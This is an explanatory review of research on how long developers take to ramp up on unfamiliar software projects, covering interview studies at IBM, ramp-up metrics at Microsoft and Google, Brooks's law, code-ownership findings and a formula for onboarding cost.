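# Ramp-up time for developers joining an unfamiliar software project

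## What a developer new to a project has to learn

Ramp-up is the time a developer takes, after joining a software project, to reach the level of established colleagues by some stated measure. It often takes new hires several weeks, according to Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues (2017) in *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, and it can take months. Cubranic points out in *Project history as a group memory* that new team members have to absorb a great deal of information before they become productive, even if they have developed software elsewhere.

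Suppose a programmer with ten years of experience joins a team and is asked to fix a small bug in a billing report that shows the wrong total for some customers. She knows the programming language well, but she doesn't yet have access to the team's code, and the installation guide describes a setup that the team abandoned last year. Once she can run the product, she finds three functions that compute totals and can't tell which one produced this figure. She changes the most likely one, and then a colleague mentions that the original total was correct because a tax rule requires that rounding. *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape* (Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar case at IBM, based on an interview with a developer. He was working on a bug report when a colleague told him that the team had built the feature that way on purpose, to comply with a standard.

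Both of these people are newcomers, meaning anyone new to the project, whatever their experience elsewhere. A newcomer who has a fix usually submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the product. A maintainer, a developer who knows the project well, decides whether to merge it. Older company studies count "check-ins", which are changes entered into the shared code.

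Onboarding is what an organisation or community does to bring the newcomer in, and it varies widely. Hutton (2008), in *An Empirical Investigation of Issues Relating to Software Immigrants*, talked to eleven programmers who maintained existing systems at various companies. Two of the companies were similar in size and ran broadly similar servers for financial trades. At one, a new programmer spent several months under a mentor and had to pass set milestones before working on the system. At the other, new programmers got change requests immediately. Most onboarding is work of some kind. Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021), who interviewed 32 developers and 15 engineering managers at Microsoft, describe most of it as engineering tasks such as fixing bugs or building small features.

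### Two interview studies

In *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects* (1998), Sim and Holt introduced the phrase "software immigrant", comparing joining a team to taking a job in a new country, with local customs and sometimes a language to learn. The phrase avoids "novice", which in software research usually means someone learning to program. Sim and Holt interviewed four recently hired developers at a large software company and identified seven patterns in their accounts. Mentoring worked, but it took a lot of the mentor's time. Problems with administration and the working environment were a major frustration. The first tasks had low priority and were often open-ended.

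Three of the four developers began with low-level details of the code and worked upwards, and they did better than the fourth, who tried to understand the architecture first, but four people are too few to show which order is better. Nine of the eleven programmers Hutton interviewed said they would instead start a newcomer with an overview of the whole system. In the IBM interviews, newcomers whose early work went well had been given a short overview and then small, low-level tasks, which suggests combining the two approaches.

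The interview study is the fuller of the two. Dagenais and colleagues wanted to separate being new to a project from being new to a company or to working life, because earlier work had mixed them. Begel and Simon (2008), in *Novice Software Developers, All Over Again*, shadowed new Microsoft developers for two months, and most of the difficulties they saw came from inexperience with a corporate environment. Dagenais and colleagues had the same problem in their first four interviews, where people new to IBM talked mainly about the company. They then looked for experienced developers who had recently joined a project at least six months old.

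The researchers ended with 18 newcomers on 18 projects, nearly all of whom had joined within the previous year. Each filled in a questionnaire, sketched the project as if introducing it to a colleague, and then talked by telephone for an hour. One researcher coded the transcripts, and seven of the participants later heard the conclusions and agreed with them. The study covered only one company, and every team used agile methods, with work divided into short cycles of planning, coding and testing. The researchers warn against reading their tallies as frequencies, since the questions changed during the study.

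They call what a newcomer enters a "project landscape" and list nineteen features of it in five groups:

- **Product:** the architecture, the low-level design and runtime behaviour, the reasons behind the design, the subject domain and the technologies.
- **Processes and practices:** the development cycle, the steps of a single task, the development environment and the system that stores versions of the code.
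- **Team:** roles and expertise, meetings, channels of communication, habits of mentoring and the physical layout of the office.
- **Documentation:** documents for developers, learning material and the means of searching both.
- **Context:** the wider organisation and the neighbouring teams.

### Six parts of project knowledge

Nineteen features are too many for planning a newcomer's first months, and several of them, such as a meeting or a wiki, are places to learn from more than things to know. The six parts below cover what a newcomer has to learn, and five of them regroup the IBM features. The sixth, recent changes, has no entry of its own in the IBM list, although Dagenais and colleagues remark that the landscape changes constantly and that learning material soon goes out of date. The examples all come from their interviews, and the last column is a judgement based on them.

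| Part | Example | Where the knowledge mostly sits |
|---|---|---|
| Access and working environment | Newcomers waited from one week to two months for a fully working setup | On paper, if somebody keeps the instructions current |
| Tools and procedures | The testing tools and the person who reviewed the code depended on which part of the system a developer touched | Can go on paper; teams often leave it out |
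| Code structure | Newcomers could not tell when a piece of code ran, because they did not know which outside components relied on it | The overview on paper, the detail in the code and in people's heads |
| Subject matter | One newcomer knew nothing of the problem domain and needed a course before he could experiment | On paper, in documents and courses |
| People and past decisions | The "bug" that the team had built in on purpose | Mostly in people's heads |
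| Recent changes | A newcomer found from the source history that a tutorial was out of date | The change on record, its importance in people's heads |

The first part involves the least learning but wastes a surprising amount of time. The IBM newcomers waited for purchase approvals and credentials, or struggled with outdated installation instructions. One of them, who lost about a week, called it "confusing, but not difficult". Procedures can waste time in the same way. Another newcomer picked up the team's development process as he went along and thought a half-hour explanation at the start would have been better.

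Code structure is harder to learn. Of all the product knowledge, only the low-level design and runtime behaviour generally played a crucial role in how newcomers fared, and this was often what the team had documented least. In the sketches, eleven of the 18 people drew the architecture and two drew the low-level design. These numbers are small, and a diagram of boxes is easier to draw, but they suggest that people asked to introduce a project will describe the overview and leave out the part that a newcomer's first tasks depend on. Timing matters as well. One developer may have been given a very good explanation of the architecture on his first day, but it meant little to him because he had not yet seen the code that his colleagues called "services".

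Even where documentation exists, it helps only if developers trust it. Hutton found that experienced programmers most trusted the running system and the source code, then the colleague who specialised in that part of the code, and put little trust in anything written about the code.

Newcomers could usually do their tasks without fully understanding the subject matter, though those who lacked this understanding said that knowing more would have made them surer of their work. Mehrotra and Berry, in *Role of Domain Ignorance in Software Development*, asked whether ignorance of the subject might even help, since an outsider questions what an expert assumes. They re-read 14 of the IBM transcripts to see whether newcomers did best on tasks where ignorance might help, and reported "very marginal support". Most activities on their lists are based on reports from only one or two people.

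The fifth part involves the most tacit, unrecorded knowledge. A newcomer needs to know who understands what, and a wrong guess can waste a lot of time. One IBM developer described losing an hour explaining an architecture question to a colleague whose expertise was in Java. Learning about colleagues is harder at a distance. Khan, Matejka and Easterbrook, in *The Role of Visualization in the Naturalization of Remote Software Immigrants*, followed a six-person team in Toronto after a corporation with 6,451 employees had bought its company. After dozens of telephone meetings over four weeks, the team still had trouble telling voices and roles apart, and one of the developers wrote a program to draw who reported to whom. About ten weeks in, the quality assurance group turned down, for scheduling reasons, a finished set of changes that the team considered critical. The team learned that this group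 in effect decided which features went into a release, which a chart of reporting lines would not have shown.

The reasons for past decisions may not always be in people's heads. In studies of mentors that Hutton reviews, the mentors often worked out the reason for a design from the code in front of them, without remembering it. So when an experienced developer leaves, newcomers lose partly that person's memory and partly their ability to reconstruct the reasons. Good records help with both. At IBM, newcomers recovered design reasons from old bug reports linked to the matching code changes, except where the entry read only "Bug Fixed".

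Recent changes affect a project's people as much as its code. When the Toronto team began its second project, many of the people it had got to know had moved to other work, and Khan and colleagues report a feeling of "starting over".

### What helped newcomers settle

Dagenais and colleagues attribute the differences between good and bad starts to three factors. The first is early experimentation, which means changing real code on small tasks within the first days. When asked what had been most valuable in getting up to speed, half of the participants gave answers similar to one developer's, which was being able to compile and run the product. The second factor, which takes much longer, is internalising the project's structures and cultures well enough to find answers without knowing everything. One participant who felt settled said he knew "maybe five percent of the product", but he knew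 where to look when a bug came in. The third is frequent validation of progress, through code reviews, daily meetings or a mentor who asks how things are going. Newcomers without it would stay stuck on a problem for a few hours to a few days.

Previous experience, examples to copy from, a mentor, and colleagues who answered questions each helped with all three factors. The researchers judged that 12 of the 18 had settled in efficiently and without needless stress.

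A quick first fix shows that the environment works and that someone chose a suitable task, but it reveals little about how the following months will go. Participant 11 committed a bug fix at the end of his first day, and participant 14 submitted one in his first week, in a programming language new to him. Yet Mehrotra and Berry, who obtained the original researchers' verdicts on 14 participants, list both among the four whose start was unsuccessful. (The two papers appear to use the same numbering, since both describe number 6 as struggling with critical work.) The interviews suggest likely reasons. Number 11 was on a team that seldom checked his progress. Number 14 never met his colleagues in person, waited a long time for answers, and had reviewers who accepted only code like their own.

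Hutton tested part of this in an experiment. He had 52 students get to know an unfamiliar program, some by changing its code and the rest by writing documentation for it, and then compared how well they made a further change. He found no difference in understanding, and concluded that newcomers may as well start on real requests at once, since waiting gains them nothing. That seems fair, though the students had only a small program to learn, with no colleagues or project history. The IBM newcomers who began with code gained much of their advantage from the questions it led them to ask other people.

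### Brooks's law

This learning also takes up other people's time. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is now known as Brooks's law, though he called it an outrageous oversimplification.

Adding developers to a late project can delay it further for two main reasons. The first is training, because newcomers produce little at first and the people who can teach them are already behind schedule. Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, whom Mehrotra and Berry quote, described a new employee as "quite useless on day one or even worse than useless" for this reason. The second is communication, because a team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to coordinate. Growing a team from six people to eight increases its size by a third but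 nearly doubles the number of pairs, from 15 to 28. The formula gives an upper limit, since teams usually divide the work so that most pairs rarely need to talk.

A larger team spends extra time on communication for as long as it stays large, whereas time spent on training is mostly an investment. Brooks's law is about late projects, and this matters for training because a project needs time to benefit from it. A project with two years left can recover a mentor's lost weeks many times over, but one with six weeks left probably can't. Dagenais and colleagues defend mentoring on these grounds, as an investment of time that gives the team lasting working relationships.

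### The same learning for a few hours' use

That defence assumes that the newcomer stays, but AI agents have made it practical to contribute to a project without staying. In software work, an AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and hands over the result, often as a pull request. Somebody has to judge the result, and that may be an occasional reviewer, who judges an agent's work on a project from time to time without otherwise working on it.

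Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes 200 hours to learn. An employee who stays for three years and works 5,000 hours spends 4 per cent of that time learning it. A reviewer who gives the project four hours a month would need more than four years to learn the same material, with no time left to review anything, and much of it would have changed by then. The reviewer would also forget some of it between visits. Since an occasional reviewer can't learn all six parts, anyone planning the work has to decide which parts the reviewer needs to know to judge the agent's changes soundly, and which of those the reviewer must relearn at each visit.

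## Measuring when a newcomer has ramped up

The figure of 200 hours is made up. A real figure depends on when the learning counts as finished, and that choice can change the answer severalfold. Pluralsight's *How to decrease your software engineers' ramp times using Flow*, a guide to the company's own software for tracking developers' work, uses two end points. Formal onboarding ends after four weeks, when the engineer understands the team's basic processes. "Time-to-productivity" ends when the engineer is as productive as longer-serving colleagues, which took six months on average in data on 2,642 engineers.

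### Five end points

The first accepted change is the earliest end point and the easiest to date. It is the first pull request that a maintainer merges or, in older studies, the first check-in. To reach it, a newcomer needs access, a working environment, some grasp of the team's procedures and one place in the code to change. Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026) give a target of seven days in *EngThrive*, which describes how Microsoft measures its developers' productivity. They think even a corrected typo is worth submitting, since the newcomer has to set up the environment and learn how the team reviews code. But a newcomer can correct a typo without knowing the subject matter or past decisions, so this end point misses most of what takes a long time to learn.

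By the tenth pull request, a lucky first task matters less, and the newcomer has been through review often enough to know what the team expects. Houck and colleagues want newcomers to reach the tenth within a few more weeks. They also report that, from that point, they have a better than 50 per cent chance of predicting a developer's pattern of coding output over the following two years. That would be a strong result if there were ten patterns, but if there were only two, equally common, a coin toss would do about as well. Counting pull requests also ignores their size, so ten changes to a settings file count as much as ten new features. Houck and colleagues expect the meaning of a pull request to change as AI tools write more of the code. A newcomer who hands tasks to an AI agent could complete ten pull requests without learning much about the project.

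Matching colleagues' median output comes closest to what people usually mean by ramping up. Comparing newcomers with developers on the same product allows for products where all work takes a long time. However, the measure leaves out work that produces no code, such as reviewing, investigating faults and answering questions. It is also stricter than it sounds, because about half of the established developers are below the median at any time.

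The median can move for reasons unrelated to newcomers. Houck and colleagues report that pull requests per developer rose by more than 20 per cent during the first two months of compulsory remote work at Microsoft in early 2020, while 78 per cent of developers said they felt burned out. Anyone who joined then had to meet a higher standard, even though the code was no harder to learn.

A company can also ask newcomers whether they feel ready. Google's *A data-driven approach to optimizing employee onboarding* describes surveying new hires periodically throughout their first year. Self-ratings can cover knowledge of the subject matter and of colleagues, which shows little in the code. But they miss gaps that newcomers aren't aware of. The programmer who changed the billing report, for example, was probably confident about it until a colleague mentioned the tax rule.

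Confidence is still worth measuring. *Onboarding Newcomers in Large-Scale Agile Projects* (Herath, Ahmad and Gustavsson, 2026) uses a general model of onboarding that lists self-confidence and a clear idea of one's role among the early results. After 41 interviews at the Swedish offices of four companies, the paper recommends basing onboarding plans on what newcomers can do rather than how long they have been there. Self-ratings are also better when they cover specific abilities, because "I can release a change without help" is easier to check than "I feel ready".

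The last end point is trust, when the team hands the newcomer important work. Researchers call a task's importance its centrality, as distinct from its difficulty. Trust reflects colleagues' whole impression of a newcomer, including project knowledge that logs don't record. But it is hard to date, and it depends on whether important work comes up. A team may also hand over such work too early, and one of the newcomers in the IBM interviews struggled with critical work. Learning also continues after this point. According to *Running your engineering onboarding program*, engineering leaders see their best people keep improving for years.

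### Catching up with colleagues at Microsoft

In an earlier paper, from 2015, Rastogi and colleagues measured ramp-up at Microsoft by comparing new hires' output with that of their co-workers. They surveyed recent hires and analysed version-control records from eight product groups (including Windows, Office, Bing and Azure) that together employed most of the company's engineers. New hires made up between 14 and 49 per cent of the developers in these groups, according to the paper's presentation slides.

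Their definition of a new hire covers people who came from university or another company, as well as interns and contract staff who became permanent employees. It also includes people who returned to Microsoft after at least a year away, because technology and practices would have changed in the meantime. Developers who moved between groups within Microsoft count as existing employees.

So the study measures how long people take to get used to Microsoft as much as how long they take to learn a project. A developer who moves from Office to Windows has a lot of unfamiliar code to learn, but their output counts toward the baseline and may lower it. A former intern may already know the project on their first day as a permanent employee.

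Rastogi and colleagues measured how long new hires took to reach two milestones, the first check-in and ramp-up. They timed the first check-in from the person's starting date and counted only check-ins to the main branch, the version of the code from which the product ships, to exclude tests and experiments. For ramp-up, they calculated the median number of check-ins, lines changed and files changed among each product's existing employees in a given period, then measured how long new hires took to reach each median. The paper sets no minimum time that a newcomer must stay at the median, so one busy month might be enough.

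In the slides, check-ins are a measure of familiarity with the process, lines of effort, and files of knowledge. These measures are only approximate, since renaming one function can change hundreds of files but requires almost no knowledge of what they do.

New hires caught up on check-ins first, then on lines, then on files. The researchers withheld the unit of time for confidentiality and reported results as percentages of the longest time, so how many months this took is unknown. Across the eight groups, the median time to catch up ranged from 32 to 45 per cent of the longest time for check-ins, 45 to 81 per cent for lines and 68 to 100 per cent for files.

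These percentages imply that new hires needed between about 1.5 times (68 ÷ 45) and 3.1 times (100 ÷ 32) as long to match their colleagues on files as on check-ins. The lower ratio assumes that the group slowest on check-ins was also the fastest on files, and the higher ratio assumes the reverse. If newcomers at another company matched their colleagues' check-ins after four months, and the Microsoft ratios held there, they would match them on files after somewhere between six months and a little over a year. Even at the low end of this wide range, a plan based on check-ins alone would end too early.

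Rastogi and colleagues plausibly attribute the order to the broader understanding needed to change several files, but the kind of work newcomers get may matter just as much. Green and Jaspan (2023), in *Onboarding and Ramp-Up*, a column about research at Google, point out that developers early in their careers typically get different tasks from their seniors. Someone who fixes a dozen one-line bugs in a month will keep up on check-ins but fall far behind on lines and files, however well they know the code. The check-in records can't distinguish between the two explanations.

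### What the medians hide

The median time to a first check-in was similar across the eight groups, at about 4 to 10 per cent of the longest time anyone took, and Rastogi and colleagues concluded that the choice of group had no significant impact. Times for the slower new hires differed much more between groups. In one group, three quarters of new hires had made a first check-in by 14 per cent of the maximum time, but in two others this took until 34 and 43 per cent. A manager who tracked only the median would have missed the delays in those two groups. The paper does not identify the cause.

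Experienced hires took longer than entry-level hires to make their first check-in. The median time was about 20 per cent longer both for people with one to three years' experience or a doctorate and for people with more than three years' experience. Both groups were also about 22 per cent slower to catch up on files. The first group was 13 per cent slower to catch up on lines and the second 6 per cent slower, but experience made almost no difference to how quickly people caught up on check-ins.

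The gap does not show that experience slows people down, since experienced hires may have received larger first tasks. Former interns may also account for part of it. In their 2017 follow-up, Rastogi and colleagues found that new hires who had been interns did better than others at first, and that this advantage shrank during the ramp-up but did not disappear. If most former interns joined at entry level, which seems likely, their head start would make experienced hires look slower by comparison. The median first check-in also came early in every group, so a 20 per cent delay was probably short compared with the rest of the ramp-up.

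### Whether an early start predicts an early finish

Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether new hires who made an early first check-in went on to ramp up early. For each group, they used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the time to the first check-in with the time from that check-in to reaching the median. This coefficient is +1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

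The eight groups and three measures gave 24 coefficients. The paper's text lists their range as +0.10 to −0.39, but its table runs from +0.13 to −0.52. The narrower range exactly matches the table's row for lines changed, so the text probably describes only that row. Most of the coefficients are weak either way, though −0.52, for files changed in one group, is stronger than the "negligible to weak" reported in the text. Only three of the 24 are above zero. An early first check-in did not predict a quick ramp-up afterwards, and in some groups, developers who made their first check-in later needed less time after it to ramp up.

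The study found that an early first check-in doesn't make the rest of the ramp-up go faster. If two newcomers need equally long after their first check-ins, the one who checked in two weeks earlier still finishes two weeks earlier. Where the correlation is negative, some of that lead may be lost, perhaps because the late starter spent the two weeks reading code and asking questions that the early starter had to get to later.

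Houck and colleagues, who also write about Microsoft, are more optimistic about early starts. They report good and lasting results at one organisation that set out to improve its figures by giving new hires trivial pull requests on their first day. The two findings can both be true, because the 2015 study compared people who happened to start early or late, whereas this organisation changed the first day for everybody and may have had to repair its set-up process to do so. The newer claim is harder to assess because *EngThrive* summarises years of internal data and leaves out the full methods. A reasonable reading is that a team should make the first change quick for everyone, but shouldn't treat one newcomer's quick first change as a forecast.

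### Google's test of its log data

Google's researchers asked newcomers how ready they felt, then looked for measures in the logs that matched their answers, according to DX's *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*, a newsletter summary of the column by Green and Jaspan. They wanted to know whether a training programme, or an outside event such as the pandemic, changed how long newcomers took to ramp up. They did not want managers to use the figures to compare individuals, because that would have encouraged people to game them. They also had to account for differences in the requirements and complexity of jobs.

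From the logs of Google's developer tools, they chose three candidate measures. They then surveyed new engineers about how far they had ramped up on 17 key engineering tasks, and ended up with a sample of more than 3,000. Two of the measures passed:

- active coding time per line of code, which fell as engineers gained tenure;
- lines of code submitted, which rose.

Google normalised both figures, which generally means scaling them so they can be compared fairly. The engineers' self-ratings rose over the same period.

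Google estimates active coding time from log data and checks the estimates against diaries in which, every few minutes, engineers write down what they are doing. The researchers describe these diary studies in an interview in DX's *How Google Measures Developer Productivity*.

This is good work by the standards of the field, but the test is less demanding than the sample size suggests. Any two things that rise with tenure will appear to agree, even if one of them is the number of colleagues a newcomer knows by name. A harder test would be whether, among engineers who joined at the same time, those with better log figures also felt more ready. There is little reason to expect a clear result, because the researchers found the measures "highly erratic and noisy on an individual level" and said that nobody should use them to judge how fast one person is ramping up.

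The number of lines an engineer submits is a noisy measure of speed, because a week spent on a design adds none and importing a library adds thousands in an afternoon. Other measures of speed are similarly noisy. The blog post *Measuring Software Engineering* summarises an analysis of nearly 12,000 contributors at more than 200 organisations, in which the time a developer took to complete work fluctuated so much that a single figure was almost no guide to performance.

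Averaging over a group removes much of the noise. Suppose random variation typically puts one engineer's measured ramp-up time off by eight weeks. The difference between the averages of two groups of n engineers is typically off by 8 × √(2/n) weeks. With 100 engineers in each group, that is about 1.1 weeks, small enough to detect a real difference of three weeks. With five in each group, it is about five weeks, too large to detect the same difference reliably. Google hires enough engineers to use these measures, but a company that hires five a year can't learn much from them, even about its onboarding programme as a whole.

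AI tools cut the time a developer spends per line and increase the number of lines submitted, the two changes that Google's researchers took as signs of ramp-up. A newcomer who starts using an AI assistant in the second month could improve on both measures without having learned anything about the project. Anyone using these measures now would need to repeat the comparison with self-ratings, and should at least compare only groups with the same tools.

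### Three to six weeks longer when remote

Google's researchers used their measures to study the switch to remote onboarding at the start of the pandemic. DX reports that engineers took three to six weeks longer to ramp up. That delay is large enough to matter for planning, and it shows that the measures can detect a change in how a company onboards people.

It is less clear how much of the delay came from distance. According to DX's summary of an earlier column by the same researchers, productivity fell generally among Google's engineers after the abrupt move to working from home, then recovered as they got used to it. Some of the three to six weeks may therefore reflect conditions that slowed everybody down rather than slower learning by newcomers. DX also notes that working from home in a pandemic differs from ordinary remote work.

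Distance probably played some part. Junior engineers at Google had trouble finding colleagues with the right expertise and were more reluctant to ask for help. In *Please Turn Your Cameras On*, Rodeghero, Zimmermann and colleagues surveyed 267 people who joined software teams at Microsoft during the pandemic, most of whom never had a chance to meet their teammates in person. Building a social connection with the team was one of their biggest difficulties. That matters for ramp-up because newcomers have to learn so much from their colleagues. Still, a team that hires remotely today, with years of practice and occasional office visits, should probably expect a smaller delay than Google's.

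### Choosing a measure

Choosing a metric for ramp-up has to start with the purpose of measuring it. Google's *Measuring Engineering Productivity*, a book chapter on how the company's research team works, begins with deciding what is worth measuring, then turns to metrics. The matches below are a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Purpose | Measure to use | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
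| Find out whether access and set-up work | Time to first accepted change, for the slowest quarter as well as the median | The time falls, but newcomers still can't run the product without help |
| Compare two ways of onboarding | Log measures averaged over large groups, with a survey about specific tasks | The logs improve and the survey doesn't, or leaving out two people reverses the result |
| Help one particular newcomer | A list of tasks the newcomer can do alone, which a mentor confirms | The newcomer feels ready, but reviewers keep finding the same kind of mistake |
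| Plan a team's capacity | Time to match colleagues' output in files as well as check-ins | Colleagues still spend hours a week helping someone who has officially ramped up |
| Decide who can handle important changes | Important work that the newcomer has completed, and how much help it took | The newcomer meets every target, but the team gives the important work to somebody else |

Most of these signs are disagreements between two sources of information, so a team that collects only one number will miss them. The second source can be simple. A mentor who writes down once a month what the newcomer still needs help with will notice most of the problems in the last column.

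Former interns' advantage shrinks over the months, so a company that compared them with other hires after six weeks would overestimate the value of an internship. Measuring the same group again after six months would correct this with little extra work.

None of the output measures works for an occasional reviewer, who may never write code for the project. Counting completed reviews doesn't help either, because a reviewer can approve a change without reading it carefully. A better measure would be the share of known faults the reviewer finds in changes an experienced maintainer has already examined. Speed alone is misleading, because a reviewer can get faster from visit to visit while finding a smaller share of the faults.

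## Estimating how many months it takes and what it costs

The unit of time in the Microsoft study was withheld, so its results can't be converted into months for a budget. The most useful estimates in months come from *Developer fluency* (Zhou and Mockus, 2010). They interviewed people on ten software projects, then analysed change records from one large project and three smaller ones.

According to the interviews, newcomers took two to six months to become productive on the smaller projects and about twelve on the large one. Interviews can cover things that logs don't record, such as how often a newcomer has to interrupt a colleague. But interviewees define "productive" differently, and someone who answers "six months" may be thinking mainly of the last newcomer who struggled.

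Another weakness is that the twelve-month figure comes from a single large project, so nobody can tell how much of that time was due to the project's size and how much to something else about it, such as its subject matter.

### Adjusting for difficulty

After adjusting for task difficulty, Zhou and Mockus found that developers were still becoming more productive at the end of the three years their study covered. Without the adjustment, the number of tasks a developer completed per month rose with time on the project and then levelled off. A count of tasks can level off while productivity is still rising, because teams tend to give people harder work as they learn.

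The adjustment uses regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. Here the outcome is how much a developer gets done, and the factors that may explain it include time on the project and task difficulty. Regression estimates the effect of time with difficulty held constant, which means estimating whether a developer would finish more tasks now than a year ago if the tasks were equally difficult.

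Suppose a developer finishes eight tasks a month both at the end of her first year and at the end of her third. If an established colleague would have needed two days for each of the earlier tasks and three days for each of the later ones, her monthly output has risen from 16 days of the colleague's work to 24.

This result depends on the measure of difficulty, and difficulty is hard to judge from a change record. It may also depend on who was still there in the third year. If less productive developers leave sooner, the average rises even when nobody is learning, unless the analysis compares each developer with their own earlier months. Still, a long rise is plausible, and it would make ramp-up harder to define, because newcomers would be catching up with established colleagues who keep improving for years. For planning how many routine tasks a team can complete, the plateau is probably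 the better end point, because the team's task count stops growing there.

### Becoming productive and becoming trusted

Zhou and Mockus also measured the centrality of developers' tasks, meaning how much a task matters to customers, the system as a whole, the team and the project's future. Centrality was still rising after three years, long after the monthly task count had levelled off.

Central tasks are often not difficult. Changing a payment server's timeout might take one line of code, but a wrong value could stop every customer from paying. Rewriting a data-import tool that two customers use might take weeks of hard thinking, but a mistake would inconvenience only those two. A newcomer who is a strong programmer could rewrite the tool in their first month, but most teams would want someone with more experience on the project to change the timeout, or at least to check the change.

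Developers can therefore become productive before they are trusted with central changes. To complete a task, a developer needs to know the code around it and the team's procedures. To judge whether a central change is safe, they also need to know what depends on it, what the team has promised and to whom, and what went wrong the last time somebody tried it. Much of this knowledge isn't written down, and developers learn some of it only by being present when things go wrong. In three years, a developer may see only a few serious failures.

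Some of the rise in centrality may have little to do with learning. After three years, some of the earlier experts will have left, and the team has to give its most important work to the people it still has. People also get important tasks because they are senior, whether or not they know the most. So three years is a poor estimate of how long someone needs to become competent at central work, and better evidence of how long teams take to assign it to them.

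The gap matters for anyone who reviews an AI agent's changes, because deciding what goes into the product is near the central end of the scale even when the change is small. A reviewer may have to make that decision with far less experience on the project than a team would normally expect.

### A study in which experience made almost no difference

*U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (Borg, Tornhill and Mones, 2023) found almost no sign that developers with more time on a project resolve issues faster, as they should if developers keep getting more productive for three years. An issue here is a bug report or a feature request. The three researchers work at CodeScene, which sells a code analysis tool, and they used that tool to study 40 private repositories belonging to 18 of its customers. After cleaning, the data covered 7,307 issues and 457 developers.

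Borg and colleagues estimated each issue's time in development from the issue tracker's timestamps and the records of code changes. This excludes time spent in a queue, in testing and in release. They measured experience as the time since a developer's first recorded change to the repository, scaled so that they could compare projects. The rank correlation between experience and development time was −0.12. More experienced developers therefore tended to be faster, but experience accounted for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in rank (0.12 squared). Borg and colleagues call this no correlation, although it barely qualifies as small on the scale in their methods section.

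The researchers tested two possible explanations for the missing effect. One was that experienced developers made larger changes, but the correlation between experience and size of change was −0.04. The other was that they worked in worse code, but experience was much the same at every level of code quality. Neither check settles the matter, because size turned out to be a poor measure of difficulty. A one-line fix can take three days of searching, and the number of lines added had a correlation of only 0.11 with the time an issue took.

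One reason both studies can be right is that Zhou and Mockus counted tasks per month, whereas Borg and colleagues timed single issues. A developer can complete more tasks per month without finishing any single issue faster. Suppose an issue takes five working days from start to finish, including waits for answers and for automated tests. A newcomer who handles one issue at a time finishes four in a month of 20 working days. A colleague who knows the project well enough to handle two at once finishes eight, though each still takes five days.

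Developers may also take on harder work as they get faster, which would hide their progress in a comparison of issue times. In the example above, the developer's task count stayed level because her tasks grew with her skill. The data cleaning may have hidden progress too. Borg and colleagues left out issues that involved 50 or more changes to files or took longer than 169 working hours (roughly a month), and long experience might help most on these issues. However, they found similar patterns in the unfiltered data.

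Measuring experience by the time since a developer's first change is a problem. Many developers ended up at the top of the scale, and Borg and colleagues suspect that some repositories began with a large batch of code entered at once, which would give many people's work the same starting point. The measure also doesn't account for what people did after their first change, so someone who made one change in 2019 and came back in 2022 would count as having three years' experience.

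Finally, most developers in a repository are past their first year. If newcomers speed up for six months and then level off, people who are still speeding up will handle only a small share of issues, and the correlation across all developers will be weak. The correlation of −0.12 is therefore poor evidence against ramp-up, though it is better evidence against the common planning assumption that whoever has been on the project longest will finish a given issue soonest.

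### Unfamiliar files in bad code

Time on the project may matter less than time spent in the particular file. Borg and colleagues measured the latter as ownership, the share of all recorded changes to a file that one developer had made. Marginal owners, who had made less than a tenth of a file's changes, accounted for 29 per cent of all changes in the data, and dominant owners, who had made more than nine tenths, accounted for 22 per cent. The changes form a U when plotted by ownership. Borg and colleagues found the same shape, even more pronounced, in about 300,000 changes to open-source files.

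A newcomer is a marginal owner of almost all the existing code, but even a ten-year veteran is a marginal owner of any file they open for the first time. Because marginal owners make so many of the changes, working in unfamiliar code is a normal part of the job even for established developers.

CodeScene's tool scores each file from 1 to 10 for how easy it should be to maintain, and sorts files into "healthy", "warning" and "alert". For small changes (fewer than about five lines), marginal owners' median time was 45 per cent longer in alert code than in healthy code. For large changes (20 lines or more), they took 93 per cent longer in alert code than in warning code. Both figures compare marginal owners in worse code with marginal owners in better code, so they don't estimate how much time unfamiliarity itself adds.

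The evidence for even this narrower claim is thin. Alert files accounted for only about 500 of the 48,644 file changes, and the analysis divides those 500 by ownership and then by size. The statistical effects were small, and medium-sized changes showed no significant difference. The tests also assume independent observations, but changes to the same project are not independent. For large changes, the only significant difference was between the worst and the middling code. If bad code were the main cause of the delay, the difference between the worst and the healthy code should be at least as clear.

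Borg and colleagues found that bad code delayed new features more than bug fixes, although they had expected it to delay bug fixes the most because bugs are unplanned. For small changes, marginal owners took 96 per cent longer to build features in alert code than in healthy code, compared with 45 per cent longer for all small changes together. A possible explanation, Borg and colleagues suggest, is that teams pick very simple bugs for newcomers. If so, a manager who extrapolates from a newcomer's first few bug fixes in bad code will underestimate how long the first feature there will take.

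A team with a lot of bad code should probably plan for a longer ramp-up, but the study doesn't support a particular number of extra months. Borg and colleagues also suggest that the cost could build up, because if bad code drives people to leave, the team has to train newcomers more often, and each one takes longer to train.

### Figures from companies that sell tools

Many of the figures managers see come from vendors, such as Pluralsight's average of six months. That figure may be accurate, and it falls at the top of the range that Zhou and Mockus give for smaller projects. But an average over many companies combines small projects with large ones, and their ramp-up times could easily differ by a factor of two or more.

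Productivity figures for new developers can depend on the month they join. In a benchmark in BlueOptima's *optimising a developers onboarding for future success*, developers who joined in January were at least 14 per cent more productive in their first six months than those who joined in April, July or October. BlueOptima measures productivity as total coding effort divided by the number of developers, and recommends hiring early in the year. But the gap could come partly from holidays, since developers who join in July have both the summer holidays and Christmas in their first six months. In that case, hiring in January would only move the less productive months to later in the developer's first year.

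The often repeated range of three to nine months needs the same scrutiny. It is only a broad rule of thumb unless the reader knows which newcomers it describes and what counted as productive.

### A formula for the cost

A simple formula turns a ramp-up time into lost output:

**Lost output = (1 − p)T/2 + mM**

- p is the newcomer's output at the start, as a share of an established colleague's.
- T is the number of months until the newcomer's output matches that colleague's.
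- m is the share of working time that a mentor gives to the newcomer.
- M is the number of months for which the mentor does so.

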